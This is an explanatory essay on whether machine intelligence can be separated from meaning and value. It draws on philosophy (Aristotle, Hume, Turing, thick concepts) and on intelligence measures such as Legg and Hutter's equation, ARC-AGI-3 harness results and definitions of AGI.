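# Can machine intelligence be separated from meaning and value?

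## What would it mean to separate intelligence from meaning and value?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem, planning a route or diagnosing a rash. Researchers judge these machines mostly by results. A system that solves more problems, or harder ones, counts as more intelligent, whether or not it understands what the problems are about or the answers matter to it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether judging by results leaves something out. If it does, the missing part might be something machines can lack with no loss of ability, or it might be part of intelligence itself, so that machines without it will eventually fail at some tasks. The answer bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform roughly the full range of human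 cognitive tasks, though its exact definition is disputed.

Some of the disagreement arises because people use one word for several things. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts the views of two eminent computer scientists. Geoffrey Hinton believes that today's language models are intelligent and understand language as people do, while Yann LeCun has declared that current systems are not even as smart as a household cat. Nguyen argues that such judgments are about different facets of one loosely named property, and that a separate word for each facet would make the disagreement easier to sort out. That is probably right, but separate words would not settle whether the things they name can exist without each other, which is most of the difficulty.

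### Training and testing a language model

The current argument centres on language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network gives a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual token at position t. The penalty is zero when the network gave that token probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability nears 0. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or the world outside the text. These affect the model indirectly, through what people have written, and again in a later phase called post-training.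 In that phase, people write sample answers or rate the model's outputs, or a program checks a sum or runs code, and developers adjust the weights towards whatever scores well. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, efforts to improve capabilities increasingly concentrate on post-training.

Researchers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and fewer than 10% used complete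 real-world tasks. The tasks in the sample include questions from medical licensing exams.

### Capability, meaning and understanding

AI tests measure "intelligence" in the sense of capability, which is what a system can reliably do across tasks. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observed that researchers were measuring capabilities without having examined what it is to have one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes Harding and Sharadin's account: a system has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

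The word "would" matters because a single result can mislead in either direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she can track someone else's false belief because the wording of the question confused her. Similarly, a model that has completed only its first phase of training may be unable to answer in the required format and yet assign the higher probability to the right completion. The word "tried" raises another problem, because trying requires aims, and whether a language model has aims is part of the dispute. *Capabilities* (2024), which sets out to classify abilities of every kind, also lists a link to "some goal or interest" among their hallmarks. The interest need not belong to the thing that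 has the capability, as when a carpenter wants the holes that a drill can make.

Meaning is what words or internal states are about, as opposed to their form. Müller illustrates the difference in *Philosophy of AI* with a row of computer switches, some open and some closed, that carries the string 1010110. Under current conventions, that string can stand for the letter V, the number 86, a light grey or a shade of green. The string and any computation a machine performs on it are the same whichever of these it stands for. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it picks out, as "Paris" picks out a city. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things they are about.

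Understanding is a grasp of a subject that explains correct use in new cases. A pupil who has only memorised the answers to last year's exam lacks this grasp and will do badly if the examiner changes the numbers. Whether the grasp is more than a well-organised ability is disputed, and Nguyen sorts the positions by what they require. Behaviourists require competent behaviour. Functionalists require the right organisation of internal states, so a correct answer from a lookup table would not count as understanding. Grounding-based views also require a connection between that organisation and perception, action or the world beyond language. Two people can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a model understands.

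### Three things that "value" can stand for

"Value" is, if anything, a looser word. It can mean a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, as opposed to an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means. It can also mean evaluation, which is judging something to be good, bad, right or wrong. Or it can mean concern, where something matters to the system itself and not only to its makers or users.

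Having a goal, judging something to be good and having something matter to you can occur separately. A chess program directs all its calculation towards checkmate, and in that thin sense has a final goal, but it doesn't judge whether winning is good and, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't suffer when it loses. An arbitrator who settles a contract dispute between two strangers makes evaluations but may have no stake in who wins. Hunger matters to a newborn baby long before the baby can judge anything to be good or bad. The question of whether intelligence can do without value therefore combines questions about goals, judgement and mattering, and their answers may differ.

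### Three ways of being separate

"Separate" is also ambiguous. Saying that intelligence is separate from value may mean that the two are different concepts, that one can exist without the other, or that one can be measured without the other. People who argue for one of these claims often assume another without arguing for it.

Shape and size are different concepts, but no object has one without the other. A marble and a cannonball have the same shape and different sizes, and someone can know that a coin is round without knowing how big it is. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, made a similar point with a globe of white marble. We see its colour and form together as one impression, and we learn to attend to the form and ignore the colour only after comparing it with a globe of black marble and a cube of white. On Baxter's (2011) reading in *Hume, Distinctions of Reason,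 and Differential Resemblance*, Hume went further than the example requires and held that things that cannot exist separately are numerically identical, one thing under two descriptions. One can reject that claim and still accept that being able to think about one feature at a time is no evidence that the feature could occur alone.

Every object has a size, but almost any shape can come in almost any size. Similarly, an intelligent system might have to have some goals, even if those goals could be almost anything. Or it might be able to have no goals at all. The orthogonality thesis claims that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Someone can accept this and still deny that an intelligence could exist without goals.

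Separability can also run in only one direction. René Descartes built this into his theory of distinctions in the seventeenth century. Zepeda explains that for Descartes two things are really distinct when we can clearly conceive each without the other, whereas we can conceive a substance without one of its modes (its particular ways of being) but not the mode without the substance, just as a face can exist without a smile but not the reverse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* cautions, in discussing Descartes's famous claim about mind and body, that things that can exist apart do not necessarily do so. The same caution applies to machines. Capability without understanding might be possible in principle even if every highly capable system that anyone builds also has some understanding.

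Two properties can be measured separately even if they always occur together. A bathroom scale measures weight but not height, though everyone who steps on it has both. Psychologists say that a test has discriminant validity when its results do not also track things it was not meant to measure. This can be hard to achieve even for things that seem distinct. Bean and colleagues give the example of commonsense reasoning benchmarks, whose scores tend to reflect both how well a model reasons and what it already knows. They recommend testing that knowledge directly first and adjusting the scores for it. Scores cannot be corrected as simply for meaning or concern, because there is no agreed test of either.

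### Aristotle, Hume and Turing

The idea that ability can be separated from value is much older than computers. In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle describes cleverness as the power to hit whatever mark we have set ourselves. If the mark is noble, the cleverness deserves praise, and if it is bad, the cleverness is "mere smartness". A clever bad man can deliberate correctly, in the sense that his reasoning takes him where he meant to go, and get himself a great evil by it. Cleverness can therefore exist without practical wisdom, which requires both cleverness and virtue, because wickedness deceives people about the ends from which their reasoning starts. Practical wisdom also requires experience of particular cases, which is why, Aristotle thinks, the young can be good mathematicians but not practically wise. On some subjects, he says, they have no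 conviction and "merely use the proper language". Critics of language models make a similar complaint.

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason discovers relations between ideas and connections of cause and effect. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and the arithmetic guides that desire without producing it. Hume therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions". He thinks a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise, reason can neither justify the passion nor condemn it, so he concludes that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

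Aristotle's clever villain and Hume's world-destroyer look alike, but the two philosophers disagree about what is wrong with them. Aristotle thinks the villain is mistaken, because there is a truth about what is best and vice has hidden it from him. Hume thinks the world-destroyer need not be mistaken, because a passion does not represent anything and so cannot misrepresent it. Both were writing about people who want something, and Hume insists that reason alone never produces an action, so a reasoner with no passions would not act. His view supports the idea that intelligence can be freely combined with different ends, but gives a reason to doubt that an intelligence could act without any ends. In AI, intelligence now usually means success in reaching goals across many environments. Müller describes this notion as instrumental, and it too takes the goals as given.

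In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test based on a game. He thought the original question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

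Turing expected objections like that of the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that anyone who insists on inner feeling, and accepts no behaviour as evidence of it, can never be sure that other people think either. He added that examiners already use something like his game when they hold an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He listed "use words properly" and "tell right from wrong" among the things people say machines will never do, and suspected that many such objections were the argument from consciousness in disguise. His reply is strong against someone who demands certainty about other minds, but weaker against someone who accepts behaviour as evidence and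 asks what it is evidence of. A test that does not score meaning or feeling cannot by itself establish that thinking can do without them. Turing did not claim that it could. He allowed that there was some mystery about consciousness and denied only that anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

### A patient who refuses treatment

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a language model assistant that scores higher on medical licensing questions than nearly any human candidate. Mrs Hale, who is 74, has gangrene in her left foot. The surgeons want to amputate below the knee and expect her to die within weeks if they don't. She has heard the explanation twice, she is calm, and she says she would rather go home. The doctor on duty types in the notes and asks for advice. The assistant replies that Mrs Hale appears to understand the consequences of refusing, that the team should check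 this once more and ask what she is afraid of, and that they should respect her decision if she still refuses.

The advice is hard to fault, but "Mrs Hale" in that reply may not refer to the woman in the bed. The doctor can certainly use the sentence to talk about her, though the name may refer to her only because the doctor uses it that way. The exam scores don't show whether it does, because the patients in exam questions are usually invented.

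One question is whether the assistant understands refusal, as distinct from reluctance, confusion or a request to hear the explanation again. We can test this at least partly by changing the case so that Mrs Hale says no every morning and yes every evening, and checking whether the advice changes sensibly.

Whether the assistant cares about the outcome is harder to test. It may write that it is sorry about her situation, but a model trained on human writing would probably write that whether or not it cared. An assistant could also pursue an outcome without caring about it. If developers trained it to minimize deaths, it might argue very skillfully for the amputation even though her death didn't matter to it at all.

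The last question is whether the assistant can judge what should be done. A licensing exam may well include a question about a patient like Mrs Hale, but the score measures only agreement with the examiners' answer key. An assistant could agree with the key because it had weighed her wishes against her life, or because training had pushed its outputs towards the answer that textbooks and human raters favour.

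Human doctors sometimes have some of these things without the others. A registrar at the end of a night shift may judge Mrs Hale's case well and feel nothing about how it ends. But she has cared about patients before, and tonight she still cares about other things, such as sleep. No hospital employs a doctor to whom nothing has ever mattered, so human examples can't settle whether the assistant could judge a case well if nothing had ever mattered to it.

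## What do tests of machine intelligence measure?

A medical licensing exam tests knowledge of one profession, and a chess rating measures skill at one game. To call one machine more intelligent than another, researchers have to combine results from very different tasks, which means deciding which tasks to include and how much each should count. The main proposals differ in how they select and weight tasks, and each leaves some things out by design.

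### Universal intelligence

The most general proposal comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent here is anything that receives signals and responds with actions, and the environment is whatever it deals with. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the agent's situation is. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. The agent does best by always guessing one head if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent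 agent notices this after some rounds and changes its guess.

Legg and Hutter then turn the definition into an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of signals. An environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a fixed reference machine, which is a simple theoretical computer. Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments in E, and the total, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

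The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and every extra bit of description halves it. The environments cannot all count equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but examiners would mark 58 wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

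The equation gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn a lot of reward at chess and very little elsewhere. Chess also takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the score. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one.

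### Goals come with the environment

A test of whether an agent can achieve goals needs a way to give the agent goals. Legg and Hutter point out that we can explain a goal to a person in words, but this doesn't work well even with a dog or a cat. They use reward instead, much as a trainer uses treats. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and each environment determines what earns reward.

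One environment might reward an agent for every patient still alive after a month, another for every patient whose refusal of treatment the doctors respected, and a third for every hospital bed emptied by noon. Success in each would add to the agent's score. The measure gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, so a pointless task can count for more than an important one that takes longer to describe. It takes goals as given, much as Hume's account of reason does.

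The measure does not, however, count goals that the agent brings with it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and another computer scientist, Jan Leike, note that the lowest possible score belongs to an agent that calculates perfectly how to get as little reward as possible. If we reversed the rewards, so that 1 became 0 and 0 became 1, the same agent would get the highest possible score. It calculates as well as any other agent and scores lowest only because it has a different goal. Universal intelligence therefore measures ability and willingness together. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences.

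They also admit that putting rewards in the environment is a simplification. When someone touches a hot pan, the pain arises in the person, not the pan. But the rewards have to come from outside the agent for the measure to be meaningful. If the agent controlled its own rewards, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

The definition also doesn't depend on how an agent works. A gigantic table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if its answers were good enough, however much memory it needed. Legg and Hutter don't deny that understanding, consciousness and emotion exist, but they count them only if they affect performance. Their equation doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether good performance is evidence of understanding.

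### Changing the language can change the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. In one language, the shortest description of A takes 2 bits and that of B takes 4. The weight of A is 2^(−2), or 0.25, and the weight of B is 2^(−4), or 0.0625. Agent 1 collects 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, so its total is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.1, or about 0.231. Agent 2 collects 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B, so its total is about 0.181. Now suppose that in another language, the shortest description of B takes 2 bits and that of A takes 4.

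| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Total if K(A) = 2 and K(B) = 4 | Total if K(A) = 4 and K(B) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.181 | 0.256 |

Agent 1 is more intelligent in one language and agent 2 in the other, although neither agent's behaviour has changed. By contrast, measuring people's height in feet instead of metres changes the numbers but not who is taller.

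Legg and Hutter knew about this problem, which is partly contained by a theorem that limits how much K can change. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if we add a translator, so switching languages lengthens the shortest description of any environment by at most the length of the translator. But even a few bits can matter, because each bit changes a weight by a factor of two. In the example, a shift of 2 bits changes both weights by a factor of four and reverses the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple, but conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to choose the right reference machine.

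Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of language can affect the score. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI gets the highest possible universal intelligence score when it and the scorer use the same language. They allowed any universal prior, which is a set of weights that gives every environment a positive weight and adds up to at most 1. Changing the prior has the same effect as changing the language.

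One of their proofs uses an environment built so that AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Another proof builds the bias into AIXI itself. For any rule of conduct that a computer could follow, we can give AIXI a prior on which any departure from the rule probably leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI will obey the rule as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the rule, it never learns that departing would not have led to zero reward. So for any such rule, even "do nothing", some prior puts the rule's intelligence score as close as we like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely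 subjective".

"Subjective" is a strong word for this, because once someone has fixed the language, every agent has a definite score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The proofs rule out a ranking that holds in every language. Leike and Hutter accept that the rigged languages should count as unnatural, but they know of no successful account of what makes a language natural. If we require a good language to have short translators to and from a standard one, we still have to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well, and adds that extra exploration reduces the problem. Exploration might help an agent with a bad prior, but it doesn't determine which tasks an intelligence test should weight most heavily.

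Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a usable test from the equation "is not straightforward". One approach is to test agents on a sample of randomly generated environments, but generating them still requires a language to write them in.

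### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or by writing the necessary knowledge into the program themselves. Similarly, two people may speak equally good Portuguese, one after six months of lessons and the other after ten years. To judge their intelligence, we would want to know how long each had studied, and we would also want to know whether either of them already spoke Spanish.

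Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Roughly, his formula divides the difficulty of generalising to a task by the sum of the system's priors (what it had built in) and its experience (what it had to go through to learn the task). The difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what the system was prepared for. The formula then averages the results over a range of tasks, with weights for their value and for the level of skill. A system that needs little preparation for very unfamiliar tasks scores highly. Someone still has to choose the tasks and the weights, so this definition also leaves room for the disagreement that Leike and Hutter exposed.

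The ARC-AGI tests apply the idea. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The only prior knowledge the solver needs is what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. The newest version consists of small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover how each game works and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*).

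In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent receives a reward signal at every step, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to infer the goal from sparse clues. But the designer still sets that goal. A player that studied the colours instead of looking for the exit would get a low score, whatever it learned about them.

ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the number of actions a player needs with the number that human testers needed. About 500 members of the public played the games before the release, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve every game, but any one person may not solve all of them efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the published game records to estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

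ARC-AGI-3 leaves out language and knowledge of the world by design, so it can't show whether a system can read a contract or advise a patient. It also measures only part of intelligence as Chollet defined it. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needed inside the game, but not how much it had beforehand. A language model has already trained on far more text than any person could read. Unfamiliar games make that training less useful, but the score doesn't adjust for it.

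### Two scores for one model

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI's researchers still found this surprisingly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so they looked for the cause in the test's harness. This is the software that gives the model each new state of the game, keeps some record of what has happened and sends the model's chosen action back to the test.

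The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so before the next one the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories instead of cutting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but the foundation later saw a similar effect in its own tests.

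Those tests were run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores on games that are not public. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run. Both were the highest scores on those games when ARC Prize published them. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate system has scored 100%, but on the public demonstration games, which its builders could study in advance.

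More reasoning didn't make up for the lost memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning switched off scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. If someone played chess by post and each morning forgot everything about the game except what she had written on a card the day before, her results would depend on her notes as well as her skill at chess.

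The foundation at first allowed no custom harnesses on its official leaderboard, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it. The Decoder describes a trial that supports this concern, in which Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, scored 97.1% on a game it knew with the help of a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. But the Provider Adapter gives the model a better memory, which would help with almost any long task, and contains no strategies for particular games.

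ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's models under the same conditions, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. It also seems the fairer comparison with people, since human testers didn't have to forget their reasoning after every move. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

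A capability score depends on the conditions a model works under as well as on the model itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% under different conditions. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's 62.7% is the fair comparison, and it is still a large improvement.

A score of 99.9% also leaves no room to measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, and says the model has reached the limit of what both tests can measure. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that its games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of what people do.

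### Comparing machines with people

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed defining AGI by comparing machines with people across many abilities. They rated how well a system performs separately from how broad its abilities are. An "emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of adults who have the relevant skill, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rated the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging.

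The levels describe what a system can do, not how it does it, so they don't require understanding or consciousness. They don't require physical skills either. A system doesn't have to be in use, because Morris and colleagues wanted to describe its potential rather than its effect on the economy. They supplied no benchmark for the grid, so two people could accept every definition in it and still disagree about a system's level because they had tested it on different tasks.

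*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mind. Psychologists have long sorted human mental abilities into broad groups, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a standard version of that scheme to select ten, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each contributes up to 10% of a system's total score. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

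GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, but its total score doesn't reveal the memory failure. In principle, a system could score 90% even if it forgot everything it learned by the next day. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. Equal weights are easier to understand than Kolmogorov complexity, but nothing in psychology implies that hearing should count exactly as much as reasoning. The definition leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to assess the mind and not the body, and it also leaves out most specialised professional knowledge. Its scores are based on a system's answers and don't measure whether the system means anything by them.

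### One property or many

Anyone can add up scores on unrelated tasks, as decathlon judges do, but the total may not reflect anything in the system that explains its results. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disagreements about AI to the question of whether it does. Realists hold that intelligence is a single process, the same in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists think that intelligence consists of many different processes with no common scale, so they consider it a mistake to ask whether an octopus is more intelligent than a chess program.

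Realists can point out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a number called g, for general intelligence. Similarly, larger language models have tended to improve on many tasks at once. Realists interpret this as growth in a general capacity, while pluralists see separate improvements on separate benchmarks.

The pattern alone doesn't show which view is right. A company that spends more on data and computing power will usually get a model that is better at law, medicine and programming, even if the three abilities have nothing else in common. Similarly, a rich school may have both a better orchestra and a better football team without one talent explaining both. Changing one ability and seeing what else changes would give stronger evidence. If training a model only on geometry also made it better at contract law,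 that would support the realists, especially if the same happened with many other pairs of subjects.

Pluralists often argue from animals. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works very well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good route under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the scientist who describes it.

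The example gives pluralists only limited support. An animal that could use both methods and switch between them would do well in both places, so the existence of specialists doesn't show that general ability is impossible. Pluralists can fairly reply that a second method requires extra brain tissue and energy, and that how much of these is worth devoting to it depends on where the animal lives. But Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralists count every strategy that works in its own setting as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

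To avoid this dispute, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend in *On the Measure of a Model* that we measure generality instead of intelligence. They first define generality as a model's average performance over a range of tasks. They also want to know how quickly success declines as tasks get harder, because a model that fails the easiest questions may have the same average as one that fails the hardest. Neither measure requires us to assume that a hidden property produces the scores. They add that rankings on earlier ARC-AGI tests differed from rankings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

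That difference is a good reason not to use a puzzle score to predict how useful people will find a model. It is weaker evidence against a general capacity, because voters may also reward a friendly tone or a tidy layout. Replacing intelligence with generality doesn't remove the problem that Leike and Hutter found. An average over tasks depends on how often each task appears, so changing those frequencies may change which of two agents comes out as more general. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but someone has to decide what the sample should represent. People who use such averages to call one machine more intelligent than another may therefore be making a value judgement.

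Legg and Hutter's equation is compatible with both views. Oldenburg and colleagues count it as realist because it puts results from every environment on one scale. But Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities and don't specify what those capacities must be, so a high score could come from one mechanism or many unrelated ones. If there is one mechanism, we can ask once whether it could work without understanding, but if there are many, the answer may differ from task to task. For example, a machine might need to understand patients to advise them well but need no understanding to win at chess.

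## Is calling a machine intelligent a value judgement?

Values can enter an intelligence test through the choice of tasks and their weights. Some critics think values enter even earlier, with the word "intelligent" itself, because to call something intelligent is to praise it. If these critics are right, no definition of AGI can be neutral, however carefully its designers choose the tasks.

### Thick concepts

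A thick concept, such as "cruel" or "brave", describes and evaluates at once. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Max says that Jane is courageous, which evaluates her positively and also describes her as willing to face risk. If he had said only that she was good, we would know that he approved of her but very little about what she was like. Philosophers call "good", "wrong" and "ought" thin concepts for this reason. Thick concepts need not be moral. Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts* (2025) includes practical ones, such as "shrewd", and ones about how people form beliefs, such as "gullible".

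In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that "intelligent" is a thick concept too. It is descriptive because only certain kinds of behaviour can count as intelligent, and evaluative because judging how intelligent some behaviour is involves judging how desirable it is. A definition of AGI is also both, since it must specify which abilities count and what counts as using them well. They conclude that every such definition rests on assumptions about what some group of people values, and that researchers often present these assumptions as technical matters.

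"Desirable" may be too strong. A detective can call a murderer highly intelligent without wishing he had planned better. She is judging only how well he planned. Philosophers also disagree about whether evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or only tends to accompany its use, which Väyrynen calls the location question. If evaluation only accompanies "intelligent", a careful researcher could use the word without evaluating anything.

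But the conclusion about AGI doesn't depend on the meaning of "intelligent". Anyone who defines AGI has to select tasks, and people tend to select those they think worth doing. That would still be true if researchers replaced "intelligent" with a made-up word.

In both arguments, the values belong to the people who define and use the word. A cook who calls a knife good is evaluating it, but the knife has no values. So a machine might be intelligent without having any values of its own, even if calling it intelligent is a value judgement.

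### The choices in a definition of AGI

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sort definitions of AGI and human-level AI by the choices their designers made. Many of these choices are matters of emphasis, so a definition can fall between the two answers.

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which results matter | Economically valuable work | A wider range of things people value |
| Physical tasks | Required | Not required |
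| How the system works | It must work somewhat as a human mind does | Only results count |
| Breadth | It must be good at many kinds of task | It need only match what human intelligence achieves |
| Whose intelligence | One person or system, tested alone | A group, or a system tested among others |
| Goals | Achieving given goals | Also judging which goals are worth pursuing |
| Measurement | The definition must supply something to measure | It need not |
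| Most important tasks | Language | Logic and mathematics |
| A general factor like g | Look for one in machines | Do without one |

The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could go into an average American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks like this one out of their levels of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the omission puzzling, because checking whether a machine has made coffee is no harder than checking many of the things it can do on a screen.

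The choice about economic value is the most explicit. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that programs could do acceptably. A test based on jobs counts the work of a nurse in a care home but not that of a daughter who cares for her mother unpaid, though the two may do the same things. Morris and colleagues reject purely economic definitions because people value other things as well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this rejection is also a value judgement.

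An economic definition of AGI may not describe what a machine can do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) note in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems earn more than $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, cheaper electricity could bring AGI closer by raising profits, even if the machines did not change.

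The choice about goals bears more directly on whether intelligence can be separated from value. Legg and Hutter's definition takes goals as given. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the underlying assumption the instrumentality thesis, which holds that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and is different in kind from skill at working out which ends are worthwhile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If intelligence is purely instrumental, the absurdity of that goal doesn't count against the machine's intelligence.

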